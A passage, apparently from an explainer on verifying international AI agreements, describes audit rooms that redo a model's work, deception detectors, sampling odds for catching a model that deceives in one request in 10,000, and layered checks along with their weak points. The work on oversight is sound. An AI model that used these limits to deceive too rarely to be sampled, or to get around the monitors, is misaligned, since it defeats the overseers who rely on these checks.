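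3. At least three computers in that room repeat the model's work. The host trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the last.
4. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Both sides still have to check the parts that control where data flows, such as the splitters that copy a light signal into two fibres. But a splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

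Cankaya's audit room would check which model ran and what people used it for. Repeating the model's work also recreates its activations, so a detector could run there too. This would make frequent model changes less of a problem, because the inspector could apply a new detector to old records instead of needing it ready on release day. However, the alarms would come too late to stop any particular harm.

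Random sampling also suits hashes better than probes. Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat secretly has to avoid being caught even once, so a small sample can deter it. A hash mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong, much stronger than an alarm from a probe. If a model deceives people in one request out of 10,000, the inspector has to sample about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one deception. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that sample would produce about 300 false alarms.

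The three computers may also disagree without anyone cheating. If one calculates a score of 0.4999 and another 0.5001, only the second raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, so nothing leaves the room. Cankaya points to work that obtained identical results from several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of calculations. A dishonest inspector could still make its computer disagree on purpose, which leaks one bit each time, so the two sides would need to agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and says engineers still have to build and attack important parts of it.

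Baker and colleagues don't rely on any single design. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

- security features built into AI chips, which assume that the chips and their suppliers are trustworthy
- network taps, which assume that both sides can vet the devices
- sensors such as power meters, which assume that inspectors can estimate how much computing a declared task should need
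- whistleblowers, who have to know about a violation and be willing to report it
- interviews with staff, which work only if people who lie give themselves away
- national intelligence agencies, whose findings other countries may find hard to check

Several imperfect checks can be strong together. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. Two TEEs whose keys come from the same chipmaker would not be independent.

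Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers that depend on hardware until research makes substantial progress. They also leave open whether the agreed technical rules serve their purpose, so even a complete set of layers could confirm only that the host had run the agreed detector. Whistleblowers could reveal what the hardware can't, because an engineer who helped build a placeholder knows that it is one. Whether anyone would come forward depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to the host.
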